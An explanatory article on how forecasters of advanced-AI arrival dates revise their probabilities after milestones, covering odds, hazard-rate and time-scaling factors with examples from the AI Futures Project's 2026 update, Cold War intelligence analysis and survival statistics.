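# Revising AI timeline forecasts when milestones are reached

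## Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, and the events that revise them

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach some advanced level of ability, such as matching top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. Careful forecasters assign probabilities to many possible dates instead of naming one. They revise those probabilities when, for example, a model passes a test earlier than expected or an advance predicted for this year fails to appear. Forecasters often express the size of a revision as a multiplication, saying that an event makes arrival before 2030 twice as likely, or that it cuts the remaining wait by a third.

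In April 2026, for example, a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts for the "Automated Coder" earlier. The group uses that name for the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median date from late 2029 to mid 2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid 2030.

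Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. Measured from April 2026, this shortened his median wait from about three and a half years to a little over two, a factor of roughly 0.6. Lifland's median moved by about the same number of months, but his wait had been longer, so his factor was closer to 0.7. Kokotajlo's probability of arrival by mid 2028 also rose to 50% from some lower figure. If that figure had been 35% (an invented number), he multiplied the probability by about 1.4. Because one revision yields several different factors, a factor means little until the forecaster names the quantity it multiplies.

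Kokotajlo had several reasons for his revision. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures their "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a system can complete with a stated rate of success. Time horizons had kept growing fast with new models, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years of human work to one, because the model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The project listed further evidence, including the revenue of Anthropic's coding tool, which had passed $2.5 billion a year nine months after release, and the views of company researchers who expected automated AI research even sooner. Kokotajlo and Lifland each published one combined shift for the whole list, so a reader who doubts one item cannot tell how far to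 move the date back.

### Reading an arrival distribution

An *arrival distribution* is the set of probabilities a forecaster gives to the possible arrival dates. The table below shows a hypothetical example as of the end of 2026.

| Year | Chance of arrival by the end of the year | Chance of arrival during the year | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| 2028 | 25% | 17% | 18% |
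| 2029 | 40% | 15% | 20% |
| 2030 | 52% | 12% | 20% |
| 2031 | 60% | 8% | 17% |
| 2032 | 66% | 6% | 15% |
| Later or never | | 34% | |

The second column gives the chance of arrival by a given year, which is what planners usually want to know. Here it is 40% by the end of 2029. The median is the date at which this chance reaches 50%, which happens late in 2030 because that year adds 12 points. The median doesn't depend on how the probability after that date is distributed, so this forecaster could move all of the last 34% from "later" to "never" without changing it.

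The most likely year, the mode, is 2028, two years before the median. The group's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, followed a modal course of events, while Kokotajlo's median at the time was already 2028. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) criticizes the Guardian and several other newspapers for later comparing the old mode with newer median-based figures, which made the forecasters' change of mind look larger than it was.

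The last column is the *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. For 2030, the forecaster divides the 12% chance of arrival that year by the 60% chance of reaching 2030 without an arrival, and gets 20%. The chance for 2030 is lower than the chance for 2029, but the hazard rate is the same because the forecaster is less likely to reach 2030 without an arrival. In a mid-2026 update from the AI Futures Project, one forecaster gave the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. By the same calculation, someone who holds that view and reaches 2030 without an Automated Coder should divide the remaining 20% by 40%, which gives a 50% chance of arrival in the next five years.

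### Target events, milestones and factors

The *target event* is the development whose date is being forecast. Its definition can affect the forecast more than any news does. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research institute RAND, cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. Their median for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, was 2116.

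A *milestone* is an earlier, observable event, defined in advance, whose occurrence would change the forecast of the target event. The Automated Coder, which is the target event in the forecast above, is a milestone for anyone forecasting AI that matches top experts at everything. Much of what moves forecasters in practice is not a milestone, because it wasn't defined in advance. Being impressed by Opus 4.6, for example, doesn't qualify, because nobody could have checked beforehand whether that reaction would count. Sarma and colleagues propose two milestones. In their view, the assumptions behind longer timelines need revision if AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or if they substantially automate more than half of AI research, but they don't quantify that revision.

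The *factor* is the number by which some quantity in the forecast is multiplied when the milestone occurs. A forecaster can prepare it using *conditional forecasts*, which are probabilities that assume some other event does or does not happen. For example, a forecaster might give advanced AI a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 if the milestone occurs this year and a 35% chance if it does not. A whole forecast can also depend on an unnoticed condition. Until mid-2026, the AI Futures Project had left it unclear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. It then decided that the dates assume development as fast as is technically feasible.

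For one quantity, the odds, probability theory dictates how to multiply. *Odds* are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a 40% chance means odds of 2 to 3. Jack Zlotnick, an analyst at the CIA, explained the rule to his colleagues with two boxes of poker chips in *A Theorem for Prediction* (1967). One box holds 60% red chips and the other 40%. A gambler faces one of them without knowing which, so the odds start at 1 to 1. Drawing a red chip has a probability of 0.6 if this is the mostly red box and 0.4 if it is the other. The *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another, is therefore 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. Bayes' theorem then takes its simplest form:

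revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Each red chip multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each blue chip divides them by 1.5. After 12 red and 8 blue draws, the blues cancel eight of the reds, and the odds are 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1. In a timeline forecast, the two boxes become two hypotheses, such as "the target event arrives by 2030" and "it does not", and the milestone replaces the chip. Unlike the share of red chips in a box, the probability of the milestone under each hypothesis can't be found by counting.

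### Three reasons a milestone can matter

A milestone can show how hard the remaining problem is, it can measure the current speed of progress, or it can change the speed of what follows. Some simple arithmetic separates these effects. Suppose that twelve doublings of the time horizon lie between today's systems and the target event, and that each takes 5.5 months, for a wait of 66 months. (The AI Futures Project's own model is more elaborate, and allows for AI speeding up its own development.)

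After Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo revised his estimate of how difficult the milestone is. Cutting the required time horizon from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings and reduces the wait to 57 months. His new doubling time changes the expected speed of progress. By itself, it reduces the wait to 48 months, or twelve doublings of 4 months each. The two changes together reduce it to about 42 months. The project's comparison with *AI 2027* also measured speed, and found that events had moved at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the Automated Coder would arrive in 2028.

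An event that changes the speed of progress affects only the time after it. If AI takes over most research programming after six of the twelve doublings, and each later doubling takes half as long, the first six still take 33 months but the last six take 16.5, for a total of just under 50. The wait would shorten even if no forecaster heard about the milestone, whereas news about difficulty or speed changes only what people believe. One event can do all of these things at once. A system that automates programming is evidence that the remaining problem is easier than sceptics supposed, and it also speeds up work on that problem.

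An event can be evidence for an outcome and also make that outcome less likely. *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* (Zlotnick, 1972) gives the example of President Kennedy's public warning in 1962 against placing strategic missiles in Cuba. An analyst applying the theorem mechanically would raise the odds of missiles, because a president is more likely to issue such a warning if missiles are coming. Kennedy presumably hoped the warning would lower those odds. For evidence that may itself affect the outcome, Zlotnick advised skipping the likelihood ratio and asking directly what the odds would be now if they had been even before the event. An alarming AI milestone could likewise be evidence that advanced AI is near and also delay it, if it led governments to restrict further research. Forecasts that assume development will proceed as fast as is technically possible leave out that possibility.

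### Where the method came from

The CIA was multiplying odds event by event well before anyone applied the technique to AI. In a 1967 trial, the agency reanalysed the evidence available before the Cuban missile crisis. The simulated analysis started in January 1962 with odds of 10 to 1 against Soviet strategic missiles in Cuba, and reached 3 to 1 against by mid September and even odds by the end of the first week of October. Hindsight may have coloured those judgments, since everyone involved knew the outcome. *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* (Fisk, 1972) describes a live test that avoided this problem. In August 1969 six analysts put the chance of a Soviet attack on China within a month at anything from 20% to 85%. Over the following weeks they gave new intuitive estimates of the overall probability and, separately, judged how probable each new event was with and without an attack coming.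 For five of the six, the probabilities calculated from the separate judgments stayed below the intuitive ones, and no attack came. A single outcome cannot show whether the method is better or just tends to give lower probabilities. Fisk concluded more firmly that the procedure worked as an accounting system, because it let people see which events they disagreed about.

By the mid-1970s, intelligence analysts were using Bayesian updating routinely. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* (1976) reports on regular bulletins about the risk of war in the Middle East. In its worked example, an analyst who puts a 10% chance on an Israeli offensive hears a minister describe the economy as one of war and scarcity. The analyst judges the remark 99% probable if an offensive is coming and 80% probable if not, which raises the 10% to 12%. Most evidence is about this strong. Schweitzer also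 had a problem with time periods that AI forecasters share. The period covered by a question about "the next 30 days" keeps moving forward, so his office had to keep discarding old evidence. If the deadline is fixed instead, the time remaining gets shorter, and its passing also counts as evidence. None of the wars broke out during the studies, so they did not show whether the method could predict one.

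Technology forecasters of the same years supplied the other half, the probability distribution over dates. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes a RAND poll of expert panels by the Delphi method, in which participants answer repeated questionnaires and see a summary of the group's replies between rounds. For possible scientific breakthroughs, each expert gave probabilities over a series of time intervals, from which the researchers calculated the year with a 50% chance. The automation panel's median date for a machine that could understand standard IQ tests and score above 150 was 1990. Delphi panellists revised their dates mainly in response to one another, but the study also recorded a revision that world events probably caused. In June 1963 and again in January 1964, its panel on war prevention estimated the chance of a major war within ten years.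 None of the experts who answered both times raised their estimate, and the median reduction was a fifth of the original value. Gordon and Helmer could attribute this only to events in the intervening seven months. Gordon later helped to devise cross-impact analysis, a method for estimating how each event would change the chances of the others.

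## What the factor multiplies: probability, odds, hazard rate or remaining time

A forecaster who calls early arrival "twice as likely" after a milestone could mean at least four things. The 2 may multiply the probability of arrival by some date, the odds of arrival by that date, or the hazard rate, or it may divide the remaining wait. These readings give almost the same forecast for the next year but different forecasts for the next ten or twenty years.

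The formulas come mostly from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, such as a patient's death or a machine part's failure. F(t) is the probability that the event happens within t years. S(t), the survival probability, is the probability that it has not happened by then, so S(t) = 1 − F(t). In an AI forecast, "survival" means that the target event hasn't happened yet.

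Suppose a forecaster gives the target event a constant hazard rate of 0.05 a year. The probability that the event has not happened after t years is then S(t) = exp(−0.05t), where exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The chance of arrival within 10 years is 1 − exp(−0.5), or 39.3%, and the median wait is 13.9 years. When the milestone is reached, the forecaster applies a factor of k = 2.

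| What the factor acts on | New chance of arrival | Within 1 year | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original forecast) | F | 4.9% | 39.3% | 63.2% | 13.9 years |
| Probability | kF | 9.8% | 78.7% | 126% | 5.8 years |
| Odds | kF / (1 + (k − 1)F) | 9.3% | 56.5% | 77.5% | 8.1 years |
| Hazard rate | 1 − Sᵏ | 9.5% | 63.2% | 86.5% | 6.9 years |
| Remaining time | 1 − S(kt) | 9.5% | 63.2% | 86.5% | 6.9 years |

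### Four ways to apply a factor of 2

Most people who hear "twice as likely" will assume the factor multiplies the probability, so that F becomes kF and 39.3% becomes 78.7%. Epidemiologists call this kind of factor a relative risk. It works well for a small chance by a single date, but it gives probabilities above 100% once F exceeds 1/k. In the example, doubling makes arrival certain by the old median of 13.9 years and gives it a 126% chance within 20 years.

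Odds have no such ceiling. A factor of k changes them from F/(1 − F) to kF/(1 − F). The original odds of arrival within 10 years are 0.65 to 1, so doubling makes them 1.30 to 1 and raises the probability to 56.5%. Odds are the natural form for evidence, because Bayes' theorem multiplies them by a likelihood ratio. Multiplying odds also treats arrival and non-arrival alike, since doubling the odds of one halves the odds of the other. But a reader who mistakes an odds factor for a probability factor will expect 78.7% instead of 56.5%. Each likelihood ratio also applies to a single yes-or-no question, so the right factor for arrival within 10 years may be wrong for 20.

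Multiplying the hazard rate by k raises the survival probability S to the power k. For instance, if a second project starts work on the target event, independent of the first and equally likely to succeed at every moment, the hazard rate doubles. The event then fails to happen only if both projects fail, which has probability S × S. In the example, 0.607 squared is 0.368, which leaves a 63.2% chance of arrival within 10 years. Multiplying the hazard rate suits a milestone that raises the chance of success at every later moment, for instance by bringing in more competitors.

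People often misread a hazard factor as a ratio of probabilities. Dumas and Stensrud (2025), in *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*, give a hypothetical cancer trial in which treatment halves a hazard of 5% a year. After five years, the treated patients' risk is 0.53 times that of the untreated. The risk ratio moves further from the hazard ratio with longer follow-up and more frequent events. In the AI example, doubling the hazard rate multiplies the probability of arrival by 1.95 over one year, by 1.61 over ten and by 1.37 over twenty.

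Forecasters who use yearly chances must also choose which quantity to multiply. Suppose the chance of arrival in a particular year, given no earlier arrival, is 20%. Doubling that chance gives 40%, while doubling the continuous hazard gives 36%, because 0.8² is 0.64. *Survival prediction models*, an introduction to discrete-time survival analysis, describes a third option, due to the statistician David Cox, of multiplying the odds within each interval. Doubling the odds gives 33%. With a yearly chance of 60%, the same three methods give 120%, 84% and 75%. The first result is impossible, so forecasters should avoid doubling high yearly chances directly.

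The last form multiplies the remaining time, so S(t) becomes S(kt). With k = 2, the forecaster now gives the next 10 years the chance of arrival that the next 20 used to have. Evans (2017), in *A Review of Statistical Failure Time Models*, a survey for engineers who predict when metal parts will fail, compares this to counting a pet's age in pet years, where time passes faster by a fixed factor. This form is the natural choice when the pace of progress changes. But it shortens the whole wait, including steps that the milestone may not speed up, such as building a chip factory or getting a permit for a power line.

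The forms also have different effects on the probability that the event never happens. The table doesn't show this because a constant hazard rate makes the event certain to happen eventually. Suppose a forecaster puts 20% on the target event never happening. Halving the remaining time leaves that probability at 20%, doubling the odds at every date cuts it to 11%, and doubling the hazard rate squares it, to 4%. A forecaster who doubles the hazard rate because progress seems faster therefore also removes most of the probability that the whole approach fails, perhaps without meaning to.

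### When the hazard rate changes with time

In the table, doubling the hazard rate and halving the remaining time give identical results only because the hazard rate is constant. The forecast S(t) = exp(−(t/14.14)²) also gives a 39.3% chance of arrival within 10 years, but its hazard rate is t/100, which rises from 1% a year after one year to 10% a year after ten. A rising rate is plausible whenever the event depends on accumulated progress, and it is common in worn machinery. Evans estimated that, under certain conditions, one steel used in turbines has a 35% chance of failing within the next year once it has been in service for about 15 years, and about an 80% chance after 25 years.

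Doubling this rising hazard rate gives the same 63.2% chance within 10 years as before, because the formula Sᵏ depends only on the value of S at that date. Halving the remaining time now gives 86.5%, because it fits everything the forecaster had expected over the next twenty years into ten, including the events of the second decade, when the hazard rate is highest.

The gap arises because, in Evans's account of the engineering case, a part that ages twice as fast has, at any age, double the hazard rate of an ordinary part that has been in service twice as long. Five years into the forecast, the original hazard rate is 5% a year. Doubling that rate gives 10%, while halving the time gives 20%, which is double the original rate of 10% for year ten. If the hazard rate were constant, halving the time would have the same effect as doubling the rate.

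If the hazard rate falls with time, the order reverses. A forecaster who expects current methods either to succeed soon or to stall might use S(t) = exp(−√(t/40)), which again gives a 39.3% chance within 10 years. Doubling the hazard rate still raises this to 63.2%, but halving the remaining time raises it only to 50.7%. All three forecasts belong to the Weibull family, S(t) = exp(−(t/c)ᵇ), in which dividing the remaining time by k is equivalent to multiplying the hazard rate by kᵇ. The value of b is 1 for the constant rate, 2 for the rising one and ½ for the falling one, so halving the remaining time is equivalent to multiplying the hazard rate by 2, 4 and about 1.4 respectively.

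The choice between the two forms therefore depends on the shape of the forecast, which data rarely settle. *Checking the Cumulative Exposure Model* (Martín, 2026) mentions an engineering test of 100 units in which four families of curves, including the constant-hazard curve and the Weibull family, all passed the standard check of fit. A timeline forecaster has no past arrivals to fit, and so has to judge whether the hazard rate rises, and how steeply, and state that judgement.

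### A milestone partway through the wait

The examples so far assume that the milestone occurs when the forecast begins, but more often it occurs later. Suppose, with the same rising forecast, that the milestone occurs after five years without the target event. If the milestone had not occurred, the chance of the target event in the next five years would have been 31.3%. In this case, "a factor of 2" has several more possible meanings.

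| What the milestone does in year 5 | Chance of arrival between years 5 and 10 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.3% |
| Doubles the hazard rate from then on | 52.8% |
| Halves the remaining time | 63.2% |
| Moves the forecast to a doubled hazard curve, at the point of equal accumulated exposure | 45.3% |
| Reveals that time had been running twice as fast from the start | 77.7% |

Medical statisticians usually take the approach in the second row. Cox's *proportional hazards* model assumes that a patient's characteristics multiply a baseline hazard rate by a constant. To allow for an event midway, the statistician adds a *time-varying covariate*, a variable that equals 0 until the event and 1 afterwards. The standard illustration, which Putter and van Houwelingen (2016), in *Understanding Landmarking and Its Relation with Time-Dependent Cox Regression*, also use, is a set of heart patients at Stanford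 who joined a waiting list and in some cases later received a transplant. The hazard rate at time t is

h(t) = h₀(t) × k^X(t)

where h₀ is the baseline rate and X(t) is 0 before the transplant and 1 after it. For the forecaster, this means leaving the first five years alone and raising only the later survival probability to the power k. The chance of no arrival between years 5 and 10 was 68.7%, and its square is 47.2%.

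Engineers run into the same problem in "step-stress" tests, where they raise the temperature or voltage partway through so that durable devices fail sooner. DeGroot and Goel (1986), in *Analysis of Accelerated Life Testing With Step Stress*, assumed that the change multiplies whatever lifetime remains. If a device would have failed at time T, and the engineer raises the stress at an earlier time x, it fails instead at

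Y = x + a(T − x)

where a is below 1 if the stress shortens life. With x = 5 and a = ½, an arrival that was due in year 15 moves to year 10, and the chance of arrival by year 10 becomes 63.2%. This applies the idea of *accelerated failure time*, the statisticians' name for the S(kt) form, only to the time after the milestone.

*Robust inference for an interval-monitored step-stress experiment under proportional hazards* (Balakrishnan, Jaenada and Pardo, 2024) lists both of these options but uses a third, the cumulative exposure model. This model assumes that a device's remaining life depends on its accumulated wear and the new conditions, but not on how the wear came about. In the example, five years on the original curve cause as much wear as 3.5 years on a curve with double the hazard rate at every age, so the forecast continues from age 3.5 on the new curve. The hazard rate is lower at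 that younger age, so the chance is only 45.3%. If the new conditions instead halve every lifetime, the model agrees with DeGroot and Goel's formula.

The last row assumes the milestone shows that progress has been twice as fast as the forecaster thought since year 0. The forecaster is then already at year 10 of the original curve and still moving along it at double speed. A forecaster who had considered this possibility beforehand would also have to count the five uneventful years as evidence against it, which would lower the figure.

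With a constant hazard rate, all four versions of the factor would agree, each raising the chance for the five-year period from 22.1% to 39.3%. Martín notes this agreement for the three engineering models, and it holds for the retrospective one too. Testing a method only on constant hazard rates will therefore not reveal the differences between the versions.

### Comparing futures with and without the milestone

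A forecaster who imagines many possible futures, and compares the wait in those where the milestone occurs with the wait in those where it doesn't, will get a biased estimate of the factor. Medical researchers call this problem *immortal time bias*. *Early objective response to avelumab treatment is associated with improved overall survival*, a study of patients with a rare skin cancer, explains it. Patients must live long enough for their tumours to respond to a drug, so those who die before that are counted as non-responders. The responders would therefore appear to live longer even if responding did nothing for them.

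The distortion can be very large. Suppose the target event has a hazard rate of 5% a year, the milestone has one of 20% a year, and neither affects the other. The target event then takes 24 years on average in futures where the milestone comes first, and 4 years in the rest. The milestone appears to delay the target event by 20 years, even though it has no influence, because when the target event happens early, the milestone has often not happened yet.

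*Landmarking* avoids this by fixing a date in advance. The researcher excludes everyone who has died by that date, splits the survivors by whether they have had the event yet, and compares the two groups from then on. The avelumab study used landmarks at weeks 7 and 13. In the invented example, a landmark at year 5 gives the right answer, since the average remaining wait is 20 years in both groups of futures.

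Forecasts conditional on whether the milestone occurs this year are structured like a landmark comparison. In the earlier example of 60% by 2030 if it occurs and 35% if it does not, the ratio is 1.7 for the probabilities, 2.8 for the odds, and 2.1 for the average hazard rates.

Even the 2.1 understates what the milestone does. Many of the futures without it this year will reach it next year or the year after, and the two groups grow more alike. Putter and van Houwelingen derive the size of the dilution. If the event multiplies the hazard rate by k and cannot be undone, the landmark comparison at a later time shows a factor of

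k / (1 + (k − 1)π)

where π is the share of the "no" group that has had the event since the landmark, among those still surviving. A true factor of 3 shrinks to 2.1 when π is 20% and to 1.5 when π is 50%. They also simulated 1,000 data sets of 10,000 subjects each, with a true hazard factor of about 2.7. When subjects without the event went on to have it at a rate of 20% a year, landmarking gave factors of around 1.7. At 5% a year it gave about 2.3. The time-varying covariate recovered the true value in both cases.

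The landmark figure is still correct for comparing a world that has reached the milestone by a given date with one that hasn't yet. A forecaster who wants the effect of reaching the milestone at all needs the larger number. The two numbers differ most for milestones that almost everyone expects soon.

### Whether a factor should last

Permanently doubling the hazard rate is a strong assumption. A record score on a coding test in 2026 might reasonably double the chance of advanced AI in 2027, but if advanced AI still hasn't arrived by 2040, the score should hardly affect the forecast. Similarly, according to *Use of the concordance index for predictors of censored survival data* (Brentnall and Cuzick, 2016), many features of a breast tumour that predict death soon after diagnosis lose their relevance once the patient has survived for some time.

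The simplest remedy is to apply the factor for a limited time. If the forecaster in the constant-hazard example doubles the rate for five years and then returns to 5% a year, the chance of arrival is 52.8% instead of 63.2% within 10 years, and 71.3% instead of 86.5% within 20 years.

A factor can also fade unintentionally. Suppose a forecaster gives even chances to a fast world, where the hazard rate is 20% a year, and a slow world, where it is 2%. The milestone permanently doubles the rate in both. At first the forecaster's overall hazard rate also doubles, from 11% to 22%. But after five years without the target event, it is only 1.26 times what it would have been without the milestone, and after ten years only 1.09 times. The factor falls because, with the rates doubled, each year without the event is stronger evidence against the fast world. After ten such years, the probability of being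 in the fast world is 3% if the milestone occurred and 14% if it did not. Much later the factor rises back towards 2, once the forecaster would have nearly ruled out the fast world with or without the milestone.

Epidemiologists have argued about this effect since a 2010 commentary by Miguel Hernán, which *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies* (Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2025) summarizes. Hernán argued that hidden differences in susceptibility make the hazard ratio of a harmful exposure drift towards 1 over time, and that it can fall below 1, so that the exposure looks protective. The ratio can also drift away from 1. In Dumas and Stensrud's hypothetical trial, the treatment halves the hazard rate for half the patients and does nothing for the other half, who die sooner. The combined ratio starts at 0.83, and their figures imply that it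 falls to 0.78 by the fifth year, because the patients who benefit make up a growing share of the survivors. The factor for a milestone that matters only if AI progress is otherwise slow would likewise grow as the wait continues.

Applying one odds factor to every date also makes the effect on the hazard rate fade over time. If the odds double at all dates, the hazard rate at time t rises by a factor of 2/(1 + F(t)). In the constant-hazard example, this factor is 2 at the start, 1.44 after ten years and 1.23 after twenty. Brentnall and Cuzick use a family of models with a single parameter for how quickly hazard rates converge. The hazard factor stays constant when the parameter is 0, and the odds factor stays constant when it is 1. A forecaster who expects some fading, but less than a constant odds factor implies, can choose a value in between.

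Forecasters can also find out whether a factor fades by measuring it repeatedly. *A comparison of landmark methods and time-dependent ROC methods* describes medical studies that repeat the landmark analysis at successive dates, such as at the start, after two years and after four. Each analysis gives an average hazard ratio for the period that follows. A forecaster could do something similar by making the same pair of conditional forecasts every January.

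### Why one date does not settle the others

If a milestone doubles the odds of arrival within 10 years, Bayes' theorem does not imply that it also doubles the odds of arrival within 20 years.

The constant-hazard forecast gives, in round numbers, a 40% chance of arrival in the first decade, 24% in the second and 36% later. Suppose the milestone had a 60% chance of happening if the target event comes in the first decade, and an average chance of 30% if the event comes later. The likelihood ratio is then 2, and reaching the milestone raises the probability of arrival within 10 years from 40% to 57%.

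The effect on the probability of arrival within 20 years depends on whether the 30% chance is the same for arrival in the second decade as for later arrival. If it is, the odds of arrival within 20 years go up by a factor of only 1.6, and the probability reaches 74%. But 30% could also be the average of a 60% chance if arrival comes in the second decade and a 10% chance if it comes later. Such a milestone helps distinguish arrival within two decades from much later arrival, but does little to distinguish the first decade from the second. The odds of arrival within 20 years then go up by a factor of 6, and the probability reaches 91%.

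A hazard or time factor determines the forecast at every date by assuming a pattern across dates. If that assumption is wrong, a factor chosen to match the forecaster's view of 2030 will misstate their view of 2040. Evans had a similar problem with turbine steel. The accelerated-time model requires the distribution of failure times to have the same shape under all test conditions, but in his data the shape varied. He turned to models of the hazard rate partly because they allow the shape to vary. If a forecaster responds to a milestone by concentrating probability around one date and leaving a long tail where it was, the shape of the forecast also changes, and no single time factor will describe the revision.

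### Choosing a form

When a milestone is evidence about a dated question, such as whether advanced AI arrives by 2030, the forecaster should multiply the odds and name the date, since other dates need their own factors. Multiplying the probability instead is an acceptable shorthand while the chances stay small, though Dumas and Stensrud suggest caution even then. Allowing a 2% relative error, they found that hazard and probability factors were interchangeable at five-year risks of 10% in only one of their two scenarios.

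A hazard factor fits a milestone that raises the chance of success in each period without bringing any particular date closer. If the target event needs an idea that nobody has had yet, doubling the number of capable research groups might roughly double the hazard rate for as long as those groups keep working. The forecaster should apply the factor from the date of the milestone, state when it expires, and check how it changes the probability that the event never happens.

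When the speed of work changes, the factor should multiply the remaining time, but only the part that the change affects. Kokotajlo made this kind of revision when he lowered his estimate of the doubling time of METR's time horizon. The revision multiplies the time needed for the remaining doublings by 0.73 and leaves other delays unchanged.

Some milestones show that AI is further along than the forecaster thought, and these call for subtracting from the progress still needed. Kokotajlo's lower bar for the Automated Coder, for example, removed a fixed number of doublings, however many others remained. In the rising-hazard example, discovering that the world is five years further along the curve raises the chance of arrival within 10 years from 39.3% to 63.2%. The median wait falls from 11.8 years to 7.8, a factor of 0.66, but the time by which arrival is 90% likely falls only from 21.5 years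 to 17.0, a factor of 0.79. With a constant hazard rate, being further along changes nothing, which is a good reason not to use a constant rate for a target event that depends on accumulated progress.

Real milestones often combine these effects. For example, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, concludes that AI systems are more useful for AI research than their general ability suggests. It gives this as a reason to expect faster progress in 2026 and to think other milestones are closer. A forecaster in this position should first subtract the time already gained and then rescale the remaining time.

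Whichever quantity the factor multiplies, the forecaster should publish the revised probabilities for two or three fixed dates next to it. Most readers can't tell from "the hazard rate doubles for five years" how the forecast has changed. In the constant-hazard example, that revision raises the chance of arrival within 10 years from 39% to 53%, and within 20 years from 63% to 71%. *Standardised survival probabilities* makes a similar case for medical studies, where a single hazard ratio for the whole follow-up period can be very misleading if a treatment wears off.

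## How large a factor should be: comparing fast and slow timelines

A forecaster finds the size of a factor by comparing how probable the milestone would be if advanced AI were close with how probable it would be if advanced AI were far off. If the two probabilities are similar, the milestone should hardly change the forecast, however impressive it is.

Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2026 considers three timelines. The target event arrives by the end of 2031 in the short timeline, from 2032 through 2041 in the medium one, and later or never in the long one. The forecaster picks a milestone and estimates, for each timeline, the chance that it occurs by the end of 2028.

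| Timeline | Probability today | Chance of the milestone in this timeline | Chance of both | Revised, if the milestone occurs | Revised, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20% | 0.8 | 16% | 44% | 6% |
| Medium | 40% | 0.4 | 16% | 44% | 38% |
| Long | 40% | 0.1 | 4% | 11% | 56% |

The "chance of both" column is the product of the two before it, and its total, 36%, is the overall probability of the milestone. If the milestone occurs, the forecaster can discard every future without it. The short timeline makes up 16 of the 36 percentage points that remain, or 44%. If the milestone doesn't occur, 64 points remain, and 4 of them belong to the short timeline.

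This is Bayes' theorem in a form that multiplies probabilities instead of odds:

revised probability = prior probability × (chance of the milestone in that timeline / overall chance of the milestone)

The fraction in brackets is the factor. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called it the relevance quotient or probability ratio, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem*. The factor is 0.8 / 0.36, or 2.2, for the short timeline, 1.1 for the medium one and 0.28 for the long one. The same news multiplies the odds of the short timeline by 3.2 against the other two combined, and by 8 against the long timeline alone.

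The factor for the short timeline depends heavily on how likely the milestone is in the other timelines. If the forecaster had been certain, instead of 80% sure, that a short timeline would produce the milestone, the revised probability of the short timeline would be 50% instead of 44%. Changing the milestone's chance in the medium timeline matters more. If that chance were 20% instead of 40%, the probability of the short timeline would rise to 57%, and if it were 60%, the probability would rise only to 36%. Forecasters can easily think of a milestone as a step towards advanced AI and forget to ask how often the same step would occur if advanced AI were still fifteen years away.

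### Why success and failure must balance

The forecaster in the example has a 36% chance of moving to 44% and a 64% chance of moving to 6%. The average of these, weighted by their chances, is 20%, which is today's probability. This always holds, because the milestone only sorts the same set of futures into two groups. Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) gives the rule its name and derives it in a line:

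P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

Here H is the hypothesis, E is the evidence, and P(H | E) is the probability of H given E. Yudkowsky takes his example of breaking the rule from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of accused witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. The judges took a wicked life as proof of guilt, and also a virtuous one, because they believed witches pretend to be good. A forecaster would make the same mistake by treating rapid public progress as evidence that advanced AI is near, and also slow public progress, on the grounds that companies are hiding their best systems. Either observation could raise the probability that advanced AI is near, but they can't both raise it.

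The rule also limits the size of the factor. A milestone can't have more than a 100% chance of occurring in any timeline, so if its overall probability is q, its occurrence can't multiply the probability of any timeline by more than 1/q. In the example the limit is 1 / 0.36, or 2.8. Odds have no such limit. If a milestone with a 50% overall chance occurs in every short timeline and in no others, its occurrence doubles the probability of a short timeline from 50% to 100%, but the odds go from even to infinite.

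If the factor for the milestone occurring is k, the factor for it not occurring must be (1 − kq) / (1 − q).

| Overall chance of the milestone (q) | Largest possible factor | Factor for non-occurrence, if occurrence multiplies by 1.2 | Factor for non-occurrence, if occurrence multiplies by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| 25% | 4 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 0.20 | impossible |

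An unlikely milestone can raise a probability a great deal when it occurs, even if its failure to occur would have lowered that probability only slightly. A milestone that the forecaster thought 80% likely can raise a probability by a quarter at most, and if it raises the probability by even a fifth, its failure to occur would have cut the probability by four fifths. People who disagreed beforehand about how likely a milestone was, such as the researchers who bet in 2022 on an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, should therefore revise their forecasts by different amounts after the same result.

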